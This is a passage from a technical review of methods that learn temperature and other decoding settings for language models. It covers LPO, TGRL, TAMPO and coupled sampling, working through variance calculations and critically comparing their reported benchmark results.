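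If the network picks the bad temperature, 1.5, the model will probably still write the right digit, and the answer will pass more often than not. The temperature shares the answer's advantage, so with a baseline of 0.58, it gets +0.42 each time the answer passes. The good temperature gets −0.58 whenever a later mistake spoils the answer, which happens about 40% of the time.

Over many answers, the advantage averages about −0.02 for the high temperature and +0.02 for the low one. Even with everything else unchanged, it would take about 1,200 answers per temperature for that gap to equal two standard errors. In a real answer, hundreds of other temperature choices share the same advantage. A typical answer from the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at a fixed temperature had about 650 tokens, and at that length an untrained temperature network would draw about 325 new values.

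The option to keep the current temperature reduces the number of random choices that affect each reward. Removing this option lowered the larger model's average from 50.8% to 47.9%, below the average for the version with one temperature per prompt. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive variance, which fits the example.

The network still seems to have learned to set the temperature sensibly. It used higher temperatures for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. A network can learn such a pattern even from a shared advantage, given enough similar choices across many problems.

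### Values that move during training

Joint training also makes old evidence unreliable. In Thinkless, the model first moved towards long reasoning because short answers were less accurate. Short answers then became more accurate, partly because training improved them and partly because the model learned to use them for easier questions, and their share rose again. Long answers became less accurate late in training, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the model using long reasoning for the harder questions. A mode's average accuracy can therefore change even if its value on every prompt stays the same, and only comparisons on the same prompts can distinguish a change in the mode from a change in the questions it is used for.

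The language model can learn to cancel out a temperature setting completely. If training always uses a temperature of 1.2, the model can learn logits 1.2 times as large, which gives the same probabilities as the old logits at temperature 1. A temperature that was too high at the start of training may therefore be suitable by the end. In the Introspective LLM experiments, the average chosen temperature rose, fell and rose again during training. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a cycle of exploration, consolidation and renewed diversity, but some of it could be the temperature network adjusting to changes in the model's logits.

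Training can also change the reasoning modes themselves. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that a single GRPO step moved the internal activations of Qwen3-8B towards the model's thinking mode, and that both reinforcing right answers and penalising wrong ones contributed. If training makes short answers more like long reasoning, choosing the short mode may save less.

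Updating only the choice avoids much of this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, fine-tune a model to write in both modes, then apply reinforcement learning only to the first token, which selects the mode. They treat the rest of the answer as output from the environment, much as if the language model were frozen. The choice and the answer still share parameters, so the update can change the answers somewhat, but it does not directly reward or penalise their tokens.

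On the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Thinkless also uses, this second stage raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.1% to 77.6% while the share of long reasoning fell from 37.8% to 20.5%, which suggests better choices. Thinkless reached 81.8% on MATH-500, using long reasoning for about half the problems. With Qwen3-8B, the average share of long reasoning on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 57.3% to 44.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.8% to 62.0%. Kim and colleagues estimate that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, their whole method needs about a fortieth as much computation as Thinkless.

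## Comparing settings on the same prompt

A controller gets better evidence if each prompt is answered under several settings and each setting is credited with the difference in reward. This cancels out prompt difficulty, but the sampling noise remains.

### The gap on one prompt and on many

Suppose a program writes four answers to a prompt at each of two temperatures, and the checker passes three answers at the lower temperature and two at the higher one. The estimated gap is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Its standard error, calculated from the observed pass rates, is

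√(0.75 × 0.25 / 4 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 4) ≈ 0.33

The error is larger than the estimate, so the results on this prompt don't show which temperature is better. Even if both temperatures had a 62.5% chance of solving it, one would get more correct answers than the other in 72% of such tests.

Averaging the gap over 1,000 prompts like this one reduces the standard error to 0.33 / √1,000, or about 0.01. An average gap of two points would then be about two standard errors, which agrees with the 4,100 answers per setting needed on the 72/70 prompt. In the earlier mix of easy and hard prompts, with one answer per prompt, testing the settings on different prompts instead of the same ones would raise the variance of the difference by 59%.

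The controller's update can also use the measured gap directly. With two settings, the exact gradient for the log-odds of picking A is π(1 − π) times the true gap, where π is the probability of A. Substituting the measured gap gives an unbiased estimate. At even odds, one answer from each setting is as informative as two ordinary REINFORCE draws with a perfect baseline, and needs no baseline. If the controller already picks A 95% of the time, the comparison has about a fifth of the variance of two ordinary draws, each of which has only a 1 in 20 chance of using B. However, half the training answers then come from a setting the controller rarely picks, and a list of six settings needs at least six answers per prompt.

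### What pooling loses

Pooling over all prompts measures only the average gap, which is two points in the earlier example, where 40-point gaps in opposite directions nearly cancel. A controller has to pool only prompts that favour the same setting, and smaller pools are noisier. If 1,000 prompts fall into ten kinds of 100 prompts each, the standard error within each kind is 3.3 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a two-point gap.

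Before training, a developer can check whether the gap varies between prompts. The program splits the four answers per setting into two halves, measures the gap in each half and multiplies the two results. The noise in the halves is independent, so the average product over many prompts approaches the average squared gap. With reversed 40-point gaps, this average would be 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.01 over 1,000 prompts. If every prompt had the same two-point gap, it would be 0.0004, too small to distinguish from zero. A large result means a perfect controller could gain something, but it doesn't identify which prompts favour which setting.

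### Latent Preference Optimization

Dhuliawala and colleagues use same-prompt comparisons to train a temperature controller, the small network described in the first section. It chooses from a short list of temperatures, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. After training, the program normally uses the most probable temperature instead of drawing one at random.

For most tasks, the program generates 16 answers to each training prompt, using temperatures drawn from the untrained module, which gives all temperatures roughly equal probabilities. A checker or reward model then scores the answers. The program keeps only the best and worst answers, and labels the temperature used for the best as preferred and the one used for the worst as rejected.

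The training method, Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and measuring both against a fixed reference model. LPO does the same for a hidden choice behind the answer, here the temperature. Dhuliawala and colleagues give three versions of the LPO loss. In the formulas, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), β is a positive constant, and c and r mark the preferred and rejected answers.

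The default is a temperature-only loss:

L = −log σ(β log P(τc) − β log P(τr))

For a per-answer choice, the difference between the two logarithms is the difference between the module's raw scores for the two temperatures. The loss therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model that compares temperatures instead of answers. If the best and worst answers came from the same temperature, the two terms cancel and the pair has no effect. With six equally likely temperatures that made no difference to the reward, this would happen to one pair in six.

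A joint loss trains the language model as well, by adding the usual DPO terms for the text:

L = −log σ(β log [P(yc) / Pref(yc)] − β log [P(yr) / Pref(yr)] + β log P(τc) − β log P(τr))

The text and the temperature share one σ, so once the language model strongly prefers the better text, the gradient shrinks for both, even if the module has learned nothing about temperature. The experiments used a frozen language model and did not compare this loss with the others.

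The last version averages over temperatures. It replaces each token's probability with

P′(yₜ) = Σₖ P(yₜ | τₖ) · P(τₖ)

and applies DPO to the result. Take the three-token vocabulary from the first section and give temperatures 0.5 and 2 equal probability. Token A then has an average probability of 0.687 and token C 0.101. If the preferred answer contains A at this step and the rejected one contains C, the update makes temperature 0.5 more likely, because that temperature favours A over C. It does so even if the program wrote the preferred answer at temperature 2. This removes the noise from drawing temperatures, but not the luck in which answer turned out better.

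The formula takes a new average at every token, which matches choosing a temperature for each token. When one temperature applies to the whole answer, the exact calculation would average the probabilities of complete answers, so the published loss is only an approximation.

### How much a winning pair reveals

On the 72/70 prompt, drawing one answer from each setting gives a decisive pair, with one pass and one failure, 41.2% of the time. Setting A, the better setting, wins 21.6% of all pairs, which is only 52.4% (0.216 / 0.412) of the decisive ones. It takes about 1,700 decisive pairs for this lead over 50% to equal two standard errors. Getting that many requires about 4,100 pairs in all, so turning rewards into preferences does not change the required sample size.

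Keeping one pair out of 16 answers wastes most of the evidence. Suppose the program generates eight answers under A and eight under B, then randomly picks a passing answer as the winner and a failing one as the loser. The two come from different settings about half the time, and A produced the winner in 52.4% of those pairs. Collecting 1,700 such pairs takes about 54,000 answers, while averaging all the rewards would need about 8,200.

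With a graded score, pairs can also favour the setting with the lower average. Suppose A always produces stories of quality 5, while B produces quality 6 in 60% of cases and quality 2 in the rest. A has the higher average, 5 to 4.4, but B wins 60% of the time when one story from each is compared. If eight stories are sampled from each and the best is paired with the worst, both nearly always come from B, so the pair gives the module no training signal for choosing between A and B. This reversal can't happen with a checker that gives only 0 or 1, because the setting with the higher pass rate is more likely to win any pair in which the scores differ.

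### What LPO achieved

Dhuliawala and colleagues trained one controller on 4,000 prompts from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), UltraFeedback (general instructions) and a set of story titles. They used the known answers to compute the reward for GSM8K, and ArmoRM, a learned reward model, for the other two. The table shows how often the per-answer controller beat a fixed temperature, with ties counting as half a win.

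| Task | Training reward | Against the strongest fixed temperature | Against the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Known answers | 50.7% (temperature 0) | 51.8% (temperature 1) |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 50.8% (temperature 0.4) | 54.9% (temperature 1) |
| Stories | ArmoRM | 52.1% (temperature 1) | 58.8% (temperature 0) |

Averaged over the three tasks, the controller beat every fixed temperature, with win rates between 52.9% and 54.2%. It chose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories and a mixture for general instructions. Most of this benefit comes from recognising the task, since the controller won only 50.7% to 52.1% of comparisons against the best temperature for each task. A win rate of 50.8% on 1,000 UltraFeedback test prompts is well within chance. ArmoRM also judged the test answers for stories and general instructions, so any errors it made in training would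 not show up in those win rates.

When the researchers trained a per-answer controller on GSM8K alone, it only matched greedy decoding.

| Method on GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (greedy) | 81.59% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 79.15% |
| Temperature 1 | 78.32% |
| LPO, temperature-only loss | 81.59% |
| LPO, loss averaged over temperatures | 81.59% |
| Training on preferred temperatures only | 78.92% |

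Always picking temperature 0 would produce exactly the accuracy that both LPO losses reached. The controller thus found the best fixed setting for the task and gained nothing from adapting to individual problems. Averaging the rewards at each temperature would probably have led to the same choice.

Training on the preferred temperatures alone did worse because high temperatures were the most common among them, whatever the task. A temperature can be preferred often just because the program draws it often. Suppose the program draws a high temperature 60% of the time and gets 70% of those answers right, and draws a low one 40% of the time and gets 72% right. The high temperature then accounts for 59% of the right answers but also 62% of the wrong ones. Only a loss that also uses the rejected answers can correct for this.

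The per-token version did less well on the mixed prompts. Its average win rates against fixed temperatures ranged from 50.3% to 51.4%, and it lost to temperature 1 on stories. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that these tasks may not need such fine control and that one temperature per answer is easier to learn from so few prompts.

The trained controller was more useful when parts of the same answer needed different temperatures. In one test, every sentence of a story had to begin with a word starting with "Ab". To form each training pair, the program ranked stories by ArmoRM score, then paired the story that followed the rule best among the top four with the one that followed it worst among the bottom four. The trained controller used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 elsewhere. It won between 52% and 60% of comparisons with fixed temperatures, averaged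 over rule-following and story quality.

Two other per-token tests used simple automatic rewards. A controller that learned from counts of repeated three-token sequences lowered the repetition rate to 0.22%, from 0.36% under greedy decoding. On GSM8K, a controller trained on known answers scored 80.5% with one generated answer per question, about a percentage point below greedy decoding. With a majority vote over eight answers, it scored 87.95%, against 87.46% for the best fixed temperature, a difference of about six questions out of 1,319.

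### Learning from single draws

Su and colleagues compare settings on the same prompts when they build their list, but not when they train. They start with 180 combinations of temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p (which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's) and pick six by the method described earlier. The six for mathematics have temperatures between 0.75 and 1.25, and five of them use a top-p of 0.9.

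During training, the controller draws one setting per prompt and learns from a checker's score using REINFORCE with a baseline. One version also receives the number of attempts allowed. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B with 95% confidence intervals. When eight attempts are allowed, a prompt counts as a success if at least one answer is right.

| Test | Attempts | Best single setting | Random mixture | Controller | Controller given the number of attempts |
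|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 71.70 ± 1.25 | 71.20 ± 1.26 | 72.60 ± 1.24 | 72.90 ± 1.23 |
| MATH | 8 | 76.70 ± 1.17 | 76.23 ± 1.18 | 78.30 ± 1.14 | 78.46 ± 1.14 |
| CodeContests | 1 | 11.43 ± 2.28 | 10.53 ± 2.19 | 14.53 ± 2.52 | 14.50 ± 2.52 |
| CodeContests | 8 | 22.80 ± 3.00 | 22.23 ± 2.97 | 26.08 ± 3.14 | 23.10 ± 3.02 |

The controller scored higher in every row, but most of the margins are small compared with their uncertainty. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain on a single attempt is 1.2 ± 1.75 points on MATH and 3.1 ± 3.4 points on CodeContests. Both methods answer the same problems, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. On CodeContests, including the number of attempts made no difference with one attempt and lowered the score by three points with eight, although Su and colleagues write that including it consistently helps.

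The gains were larger when the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step to 30% of the prompts. With these prompts and one attempt per problem, the controller that took the number of attempts as input solved 74.2% of MATH, compared with 72.1% for the best single setting. On CodeContests, it solved 19.7%, compared with 14.8% for the random mixture, which did better there than the best single setting.

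Results with other models were similar. Without the added instruction, Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points over the best single setting on MATH and 5.1 on CodeContests, where the gain was larger than its uncertainty of about 3.6 points. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the ordinary controller and the best single setting both scored 61.52% on one MATH attempt.

The controller trained on MATH also scored 71.1% on AIME 2025 with long reasoning. The Qwen developers reported 65.6% for the model, so differences in the test set-up could explain some of the gain. During training, the controller moved most of its probability to a few settings. Testing its most probable setting on every prompt would show how much of its advantage comes from adapting to the prompt and how much from finding a better fixed setting.

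### A temperature rule that needs no reward

TURN, a rule for setting the temperature automatically, did about as well on a single attempt without using any rewards. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, base it on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They plot the logarithm of the entropy against temperature and use the point where the curve changes from concave to convex to choose the model's temperature.

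In the MATH experiment by Su and colleagues, TURN scored 72.72% with one attempt, while the two controllers scored 72.60% and 72.90%. TURN does not adapt to individual problems, so a well-chosen fixed temperature was enough to match the controllers. TURN also beat the best single setting found in a search of 180 combinations by one point, either by chance or because the search missed a better setting. With eight attempts, TURN scored 76.96% and the controllers scored 78.30% and 78.46%. This is better evidence for adapting to the prompt, although a lead of 1.5 points is still close to the margin of error. TURN was designed for methods that combine many answers, so eight attempts should have suited it.

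### Temperature groups that train the language model

Temperature-Grouped Reinforcement Learning (*TGRL*; Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two temperatures to train the language model itself, and does not learn a temperature. During training, the model writes one answer to each prompt at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2. In the mathematics and coding tests, it always runs at 0.6.

The reward gap is the average reward of the high-temperature answers minus that of the low-temperature ones. If the answers are independent, the gap is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the difference in value between the two temperatures. Suppose that, on a given prompt, answers are correct 72% of the time at the low temperature and 70% at the high one. With three high-temperature answers and one low-temperature answer, the standard error is 0.52, about 26 times the true difference.

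TGRL puts all four answers in one group and calculates advantages as GRPO does. Suppose two of the three high-temperature answers are right. If the low-temperature answer is wrong, the right high-temperature answers each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong one gets −1. If the low-temperature answer is right, these become +0.58 and −1.73. The low-temperature answer alone therefore changes the average advantage of the high-temperature answers from +0.33 to −0.19.

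Only the high-temperature answers contribute to the update. For each token in them, the program compares the next-token probabilities at the two temperatures using the Jensen-Shannon divergence J, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Each token gets a weight proportional to log(1 + J / average J in the answer), scaled so that the weights average 1. A token where temperature makes no difference gets almost no weight, and one with ten times the average divergence gets about 3.5 times the weight of one with average divergence.

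To test these weights, Lin and colleagues took successful high-temperature answers, replaced a short passage in each with the tokens preferred at low temperature, and let the model continue. Replacing the highest-divergence passages made 12.1% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.7% for random passages. Replacing passages where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied made 11.6% wrong. With 224 answers per method, the highest-divergence and near-tie methods differed by about one answer.

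The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at temperature 0.3 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO at temperature 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| TGRL with equal token weights | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| TGRL | 69.4% | 70.2% |

TGRL also outperformed other methods outside mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, it solved 62.1% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, within 16 attempts, compared with 57.7% for the best alternatives. With a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, it succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for PPO.

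It is less clear that the measured gap is responsible. The low-temperature reward acts as an ordinary baseline for the token updates, because it doesn't depend on which tokens the model sampled at the high temperature. With equal token weights, and before dividing by the standard deviation, it therefore leaves the average update unchanged, so on average it can't train the model to explore more on prompts where the high temperature does better. The same gap would be the right credit signal for a controller that chooses between the two temperatures.

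The number of answers at each temperature also matters in a way that the gap does not explain. Two answers at each temperature would measure the gap more precisely than one and three, but with the even split TGRL averaged 67.1% on the 14-billion-parameter model, barely above plain GRPO. Lin and colleagues attribute this to having fewer high-temperature answers to train on, yet three low-temperature answers and one high-temperature answer gave 68.1% with even fewer. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs account for some of these results.

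### Sharing random numbers between settings

Comparisons become more precise if two answers tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, achieve this by giving two language models the same random numbers. The sampler adds a random number gᵢ, drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel, to the score of every token in the vocabulary and picks the highest total:

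next token = the i with the largest zᵢ / T + gᵢ

This samples each token with exactly its softmax probability. Two models that use the same gᵢ and assign similar probabilities will usually pick the same token. In practice, running both with the same random seed is enough.

Each model's own distribution of answers stays the same, so the average difference in reward does too. Its variance becomes

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B)

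Sharing random numbers makes the comparison more precise only if the rewards are positively correlated. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it reduces the variance for single-token answers when there are only two possible answers or when the models are sufficiently similar. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three benchmarks, sharing random numbers gave the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

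They compared models, but the same formula applies to two temperatures of one model. On the 72/70 prompt, a correlation of 0.5 between the two settings' rewards would halve the 4,100 answers needed per setting. In the best case, where B succeeds only when A does, about 200 would be enough. The method doesn't help with greedy decoding, because its reward on a given prompt never varies and so can't be correlated with the other setting's reward.

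Long answers diverge even with shared random numbers. With the three-token vocabulary, temperatures 0.5 and 1 pick the same token 80% of the time with shared random numbers and 61% of the time without them. If every token were that uncertain, the answers would typically differ within about five tokens. Most tokens in real text are more predictable, so the table assumes that every token has one alternative and a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1. It gives the chance that two answers with shared random numbers are still identical.

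| Temperatures | After 100 tokens | After 650 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 and 1 | 67% | 7.5% |

These calculations are illustrative, since real text mixes predictable and unpredictable tokens. Once two answers differ, the model continues different texts, and the same random number may apply to a digit in one and a connecting word in the other. The shared opening can still make the rewards similar, because a good or bad start affects both answers. If 30% of pairs stayed identical to the end and the rest were unrelated, the variance would fall by about 30%. The method should therefore help most with short answers and neighbouring settings, where the gap is also likely to be smallest.

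Another approach is to make the choice of settings affect the answer more and to reduce the randomness that follows it. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with masked diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Its controller draws 24 numbers before generation, and a fixed rule uses these numbers and the text so far to determine the order. The reward is for the finished answer, so this is also a bandit problem with one choice per answer.

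*CORD* reports in its abstract that average success across three models and five benchmarks rose from 32.0% with the standard order to 48.2%, but its introduction gives 30.6% and 50.5%. If a single prompt had success rates of 32% and 48.2% under two orders, the gap would equal two standard errors with about 70 answers under each order.

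## Learning about settings from text already written

Testing several settings on the same prompt takes at least one new answer per setting. Learning from text the program already has takes less computation. The language model's logits determine how likely each token would have been at any temperature or top-p value, so the program can calculate how likely a whole answer would have been under settings it didn't use. It only has to rescale the logits, apply any truncation and redo the softmax at every token. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, got probabilities for 29 decoding configurations from the stored logits of a single pass through the model.

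The harder part is using an answer's reward as evidence about a setting that did not produce it.

### Reweighting an answer

Importance weighting is the standard unbiased method. Suppose the program wrote answer y under setting s and wants the value of another setting u. It gives the answer a weight equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two settings:

w(y) = p(y | x, u) / p(y | x, s)

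The average of w(y) · R(x, y) over answers written under s is then exactly V(x, u), because the probability under s cancels.

Suppose an answer is one token from the three-token vocabulary in the first section, and only B is right. The model writes B 24.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 30.7% at temperature 2. A program that has only answers from temperature 1 gives each B a weight of 0.307 / 0.245 = 1.25. Its average weighted reward is 0.307, the success rate at temperature 2.

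To estimate the gap, the program can average (w − 1) · (r − b). The weights average to one, so the baseline b does not change the result on average. If the two settings are similar, w stays close to 1 and the estimate can be very precise. For example, suppose the program compares temperatures 1 and 0.9 on the 72/70 prompt, with answers of 100 tokens. Suppose also that each token is a choice between two options, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 1, and that the weights are nearly unrelated to the rewards. About 350 answers, all from temperature 1, would then measure the gap as precisely as 8,200 fresh answers split between the two temperatures.

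### Why the weights fail on long answers

An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token and varies independently from token to token. Over 1,000 tokens, the variance of the total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the weights roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the effective sample size is the actual number of answers multiplied by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005% of that number. About 22,000 weighted answers would then give as much information as one answer written under the other setting.

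The estimate is still unbiased, but most runs would give a value far too low. The median weight is 0.007, and half of the average comes from the roughly one answer in 1,300 whose weight is above 148.

The same assumption of a 0.99 probability per token shows the cause. About 90% of 1,000-token answers contain no unlikely tokens at temperature 0.5, compared with only one in 23,000 at temperature 1. So almost everything the model writes at temperature 1 is text it would rarely write at 0.5. The table gives the effective share of the sample when the program uses answers from temperature 1 to judge a lower temperature.

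| Tokens in the answer | Judging temperature 0.9 | Judging temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 91% |
| 100 | 85% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.005% |
| 5,000 | 0.03% | practically 0 |

At 1,000 tokens, even the comparison with temperature 0.9 is no more precise than writing fresh answers at both temperatures.

Real temperatures can be further apart than this. Lin and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-32B's next-token probabilities differ between temperatures 0.3 and 1.2. In randomly chosen passages, the Jensen-Shannon divergence averaged 0.0064 per token. By an inequality they prove, this implies a standard deviation of at least 0.23 per token under the same lognormal approximation, so the effective share after 1,000 tokens would be less than e⁻⁵⁰.

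Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the example with a variance of 10, a cap of 10 keeps only about 30% of the average weight, so a success rate of 72% would look like 22%. The cap doesn't affect the setting used to generate the answers, because its weights are all exactly 1, so capping favours the setting the controller already uses. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the scale, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on one or two answers.

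Top-p makes the problem worse because it gives some texts a probability of zero. If the program wrote its answers without truncation, a single token outside the top-p set reduces an answer's weight to zero. If truncation removes an average of 1% of the probability per token, only one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 keeps any weight. Using truncated answers to evaluate an untruncated setting makes the method biased. Those answers never contain the removed tokens, so they provide no information about most of the text that the untruncated setting would produce. Su and colleagues mention this change in the possible outputs as one reason training programs usually leave top-k and top-p fixed.

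### TAMPO

Dang and colleagues avoid huge weights by comparing an answer's likelihoods across all the temperatures in a list and turning them into shares that sum to one. Their method, Temperature Adaptive Meta Policy Optimization (TAMPO), picks temperatures for training a language model. It does not read the prompt. Every answer in a training step uses the same temperature, and the developers discard the learned distribution once training ends. The list runs from 0.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Each training step works as follows:

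1. Draw a temperature from the current distribution, write eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and calculate their advantages with GRPO.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood of every answer at each of the ten temperatures.
3. Turn each answer's ten log-likelihoods into shares with sparsemax, a function similar to softmax that can give low scores a share of exactly zero.
4. Multiply the shares by the answer's advantage. A good answer adds credit to the temperatures most likely to produce it, and a bad answer subtracts credit from them.
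5. Average each temperature's credit over all 256 answers, and mix the result into a running average with a weight of 5%.
6. Subtract the lowest running average from all ten and rescale them to sum to one. This is the new distribution.

For the first 10% of training, the temperature stays at 1 while the credits build up.

The last step removes the scale of the credits. Running averages of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 give probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and so do averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A tiny difference caused by noise can therefore produce a strong preference.

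The third step depends on whether the likelihood is averaged or summed over tokens, which the paper leaves unclear. Dang and colleagues first define it as an average, but their formula for the credit uses the sum. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has average log-likelihoods of −0.30, −0.28 and −0.31 at three temperatures. Sparsemax turns these averages into shares of 33%, 35% and 32%. The sums are −300, −280 and −310, which sparsemax turns into shares of 0%, 100% and 0%.

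### Conflicting results

Dang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps and tested it at temperature 1 on five mathematics benchmarks. TAMPO averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.6% for the best of three fixed training temperatures and 42.8% for a schedule that rose from 0.9 to 1.5. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 63.8%, versus 62.1% for the best fixed temperature. Training took just under ten hours, no longer than usual. On ECQA, a test of common sense, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% with TAMPO and 75.1% with ordinary GRPO.

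The single-attempt scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30 and 40, so the researchers seem to have used one answer per problem. Random variation on these two small benchmarks alone gives the difference between two five-benchmark averages a standard error of about two points, which is as large as TAMPO's lead.

The result also depends on at least two of TAMPO's own settings, so a method meant to replace the search for a temperature needs tuning itself. Dang and colleagues tried two other weights for the running average and three other ways of drawing a temperature from the distribution. These five variants scored between 40.9% and 43.6%, and three of them did worse than the best fixed temperature.

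Two other groups tested TAMPO as a competitor to their own methods. The table compares average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics.

| Tested by | Model | Best fixed temperature | TAMPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.6% | 44.5% | +1.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.36% | 28.28% | −1.08 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 39.60% | 38.83% | −0.77 |
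| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 67.0% | 68.0% | +1.0 |

The four differences average about a quarter of a point. Zhou and colleagues' tests are less noisy than the original ones because they used eight answers per problem and included the much larger Omni-Math benchmark. On Omni-Math, TAMPO trailed the best fixed temperature by 0.15 points with the smaller model and 0.43 with the larger one. With eight attempts allowed per problem, TAMPO was slightly ahead with the larger model, at 69.2% against 68.4%.

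Zhou and colleagues, however, tested a different version of the method. It uses each temperature's share of the total likelihood instead of sparsemax. It also draws temperatures with a top-p of 0.9 instead of 0.7, a change that alone lowered the average from 44.5% to 43.0% in the original experiments. They give the smoothing constant as 0.9, which could mean a weight of either 10% or 90% on new evidence. The models, training problems and answer lengths also differed.

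It may be fairer to compare TAMPO with a fixed temperature chosen without a search, since trying three temperatures means training three models. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, TAMPO scored about 0.4 points below the average score of the three fixed temperatures with the smaller model and about 0.3 points above it with the larger one. So far there is little evidence that TAMPO does better than a reasonable temperature picked arbitrarily.

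### Why likelihood can favour the wrong temperature

TAMPO assumes that a temperature deserves credit if it makes good answers likely. This is correct when a prompt has only one right answer, because the probability of that answer is then the temperature's success rate. It can fail when there are several right answers. In the three-token example, suppose that A and C are right and B is wrong. The success rate is 88% at temperature 0.5, 76% at temperature 1 and 69% at temperature 2. But C is most likely at temperature 2, so a program that assigns credit based on a sampled C gives most of it to the worst of the three temperatures.

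Averaging over many answers can correct this. Suppose the program samples all temperatures equally often, subtracts the same baseline from every answer's reward, and credits each temperature with the result times its share of the likelihood. A temperature's average credit is then proportional to its value minus the baseline, so the temperatures are ranked correctly. The weights also can't explode, because the shares never exceed one. Latent Preference Optimization uses a similar idea in its loss that averages over temperatures. On a long answer, though, the temperature used to generate it usually has nearly all of the likelihood, and the method becomes ordinary REINFORCE.

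Each GRPO group in TAMPO comes from a single temperature, and the groups share no common baseline. A group's advantages therefore average to zero and, as Lin and colleagues point out, can't directly show whether a higher temperature would help. The likelihoods supply some of the missing information. If right answers are more surprising than wrong ones, relative to what the model expected at each step, then a slightly higher temperature would raise the success rate. This is exact for very small changes but does not extend to a jump from 0.6 to 1.5.

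A small example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose a model writes four kinds of answer at three temperatures.

| Kind of answer | Low | Middle | High | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 50% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Unusual | 0% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Erratic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| **Value of the temperature** | **72%** | **70%** | **40%** | |

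The low temperature is best. Suppose the program draws each temperature equally often, with many answers per group, and does not divide by the standard deviation. At the high temperature, unusual answers do much better than erratic ones. Unusual answers are equally likely at the middle and high temperatures, so the middle temperature gets half of this large credit. The low temperature gets none of it, because unusual answers never occur there. TAMPO's last step assigns probabilities of 36% to the low temperature, 64% to the middle one and zero to the high one.

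If the program now stopped drawing the high temperature, later credits would rank it above the middle one, even though no success rate had changed. TAMPO's ranking therefore depends on which temperatures training has recently used. The example is artificial, but accuracy in small models commonly falls steeply above some temperature. The temperature just below such a fall would receive the undeserved credit.

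Dang and colleagues support their approach by measuring each answer's best-fitting temperature, the one at which the answer is most likely. This temperature differed between good and bad answers. It was well below 1.5 for most answers generated at 1.5, and above 0.9 for most answers generated at 0.9. They conclude that extreme temperatures make good answers less likely. But the best-fitting temperature of a long text should be close to the one that generated it, whether the text is right or wrong. A mismatch between the software that generates the answers and the software that calculates their likelihood could also explain the shift.

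TAMPO is designed for training a language model, and the temperature with the highest value is not always the best one for that. Greedy decoding may score well, but its eight answers would be identical, so their advantages would all be zero. A controller that picks settings for a frozen model should choose the temperature with the highest value, but TAMPO's credits can favor a different one.

### AutoDeco and a smooth version of top-p

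If a program already has solutions that are known to be good, it can train the settings to make those solutions likely, without rewards. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called AutoDeco. Before each token, a small network predicts a temperature from the frozen language model's internal state, and a second one predicts a top-p value from the same state and that temperature.

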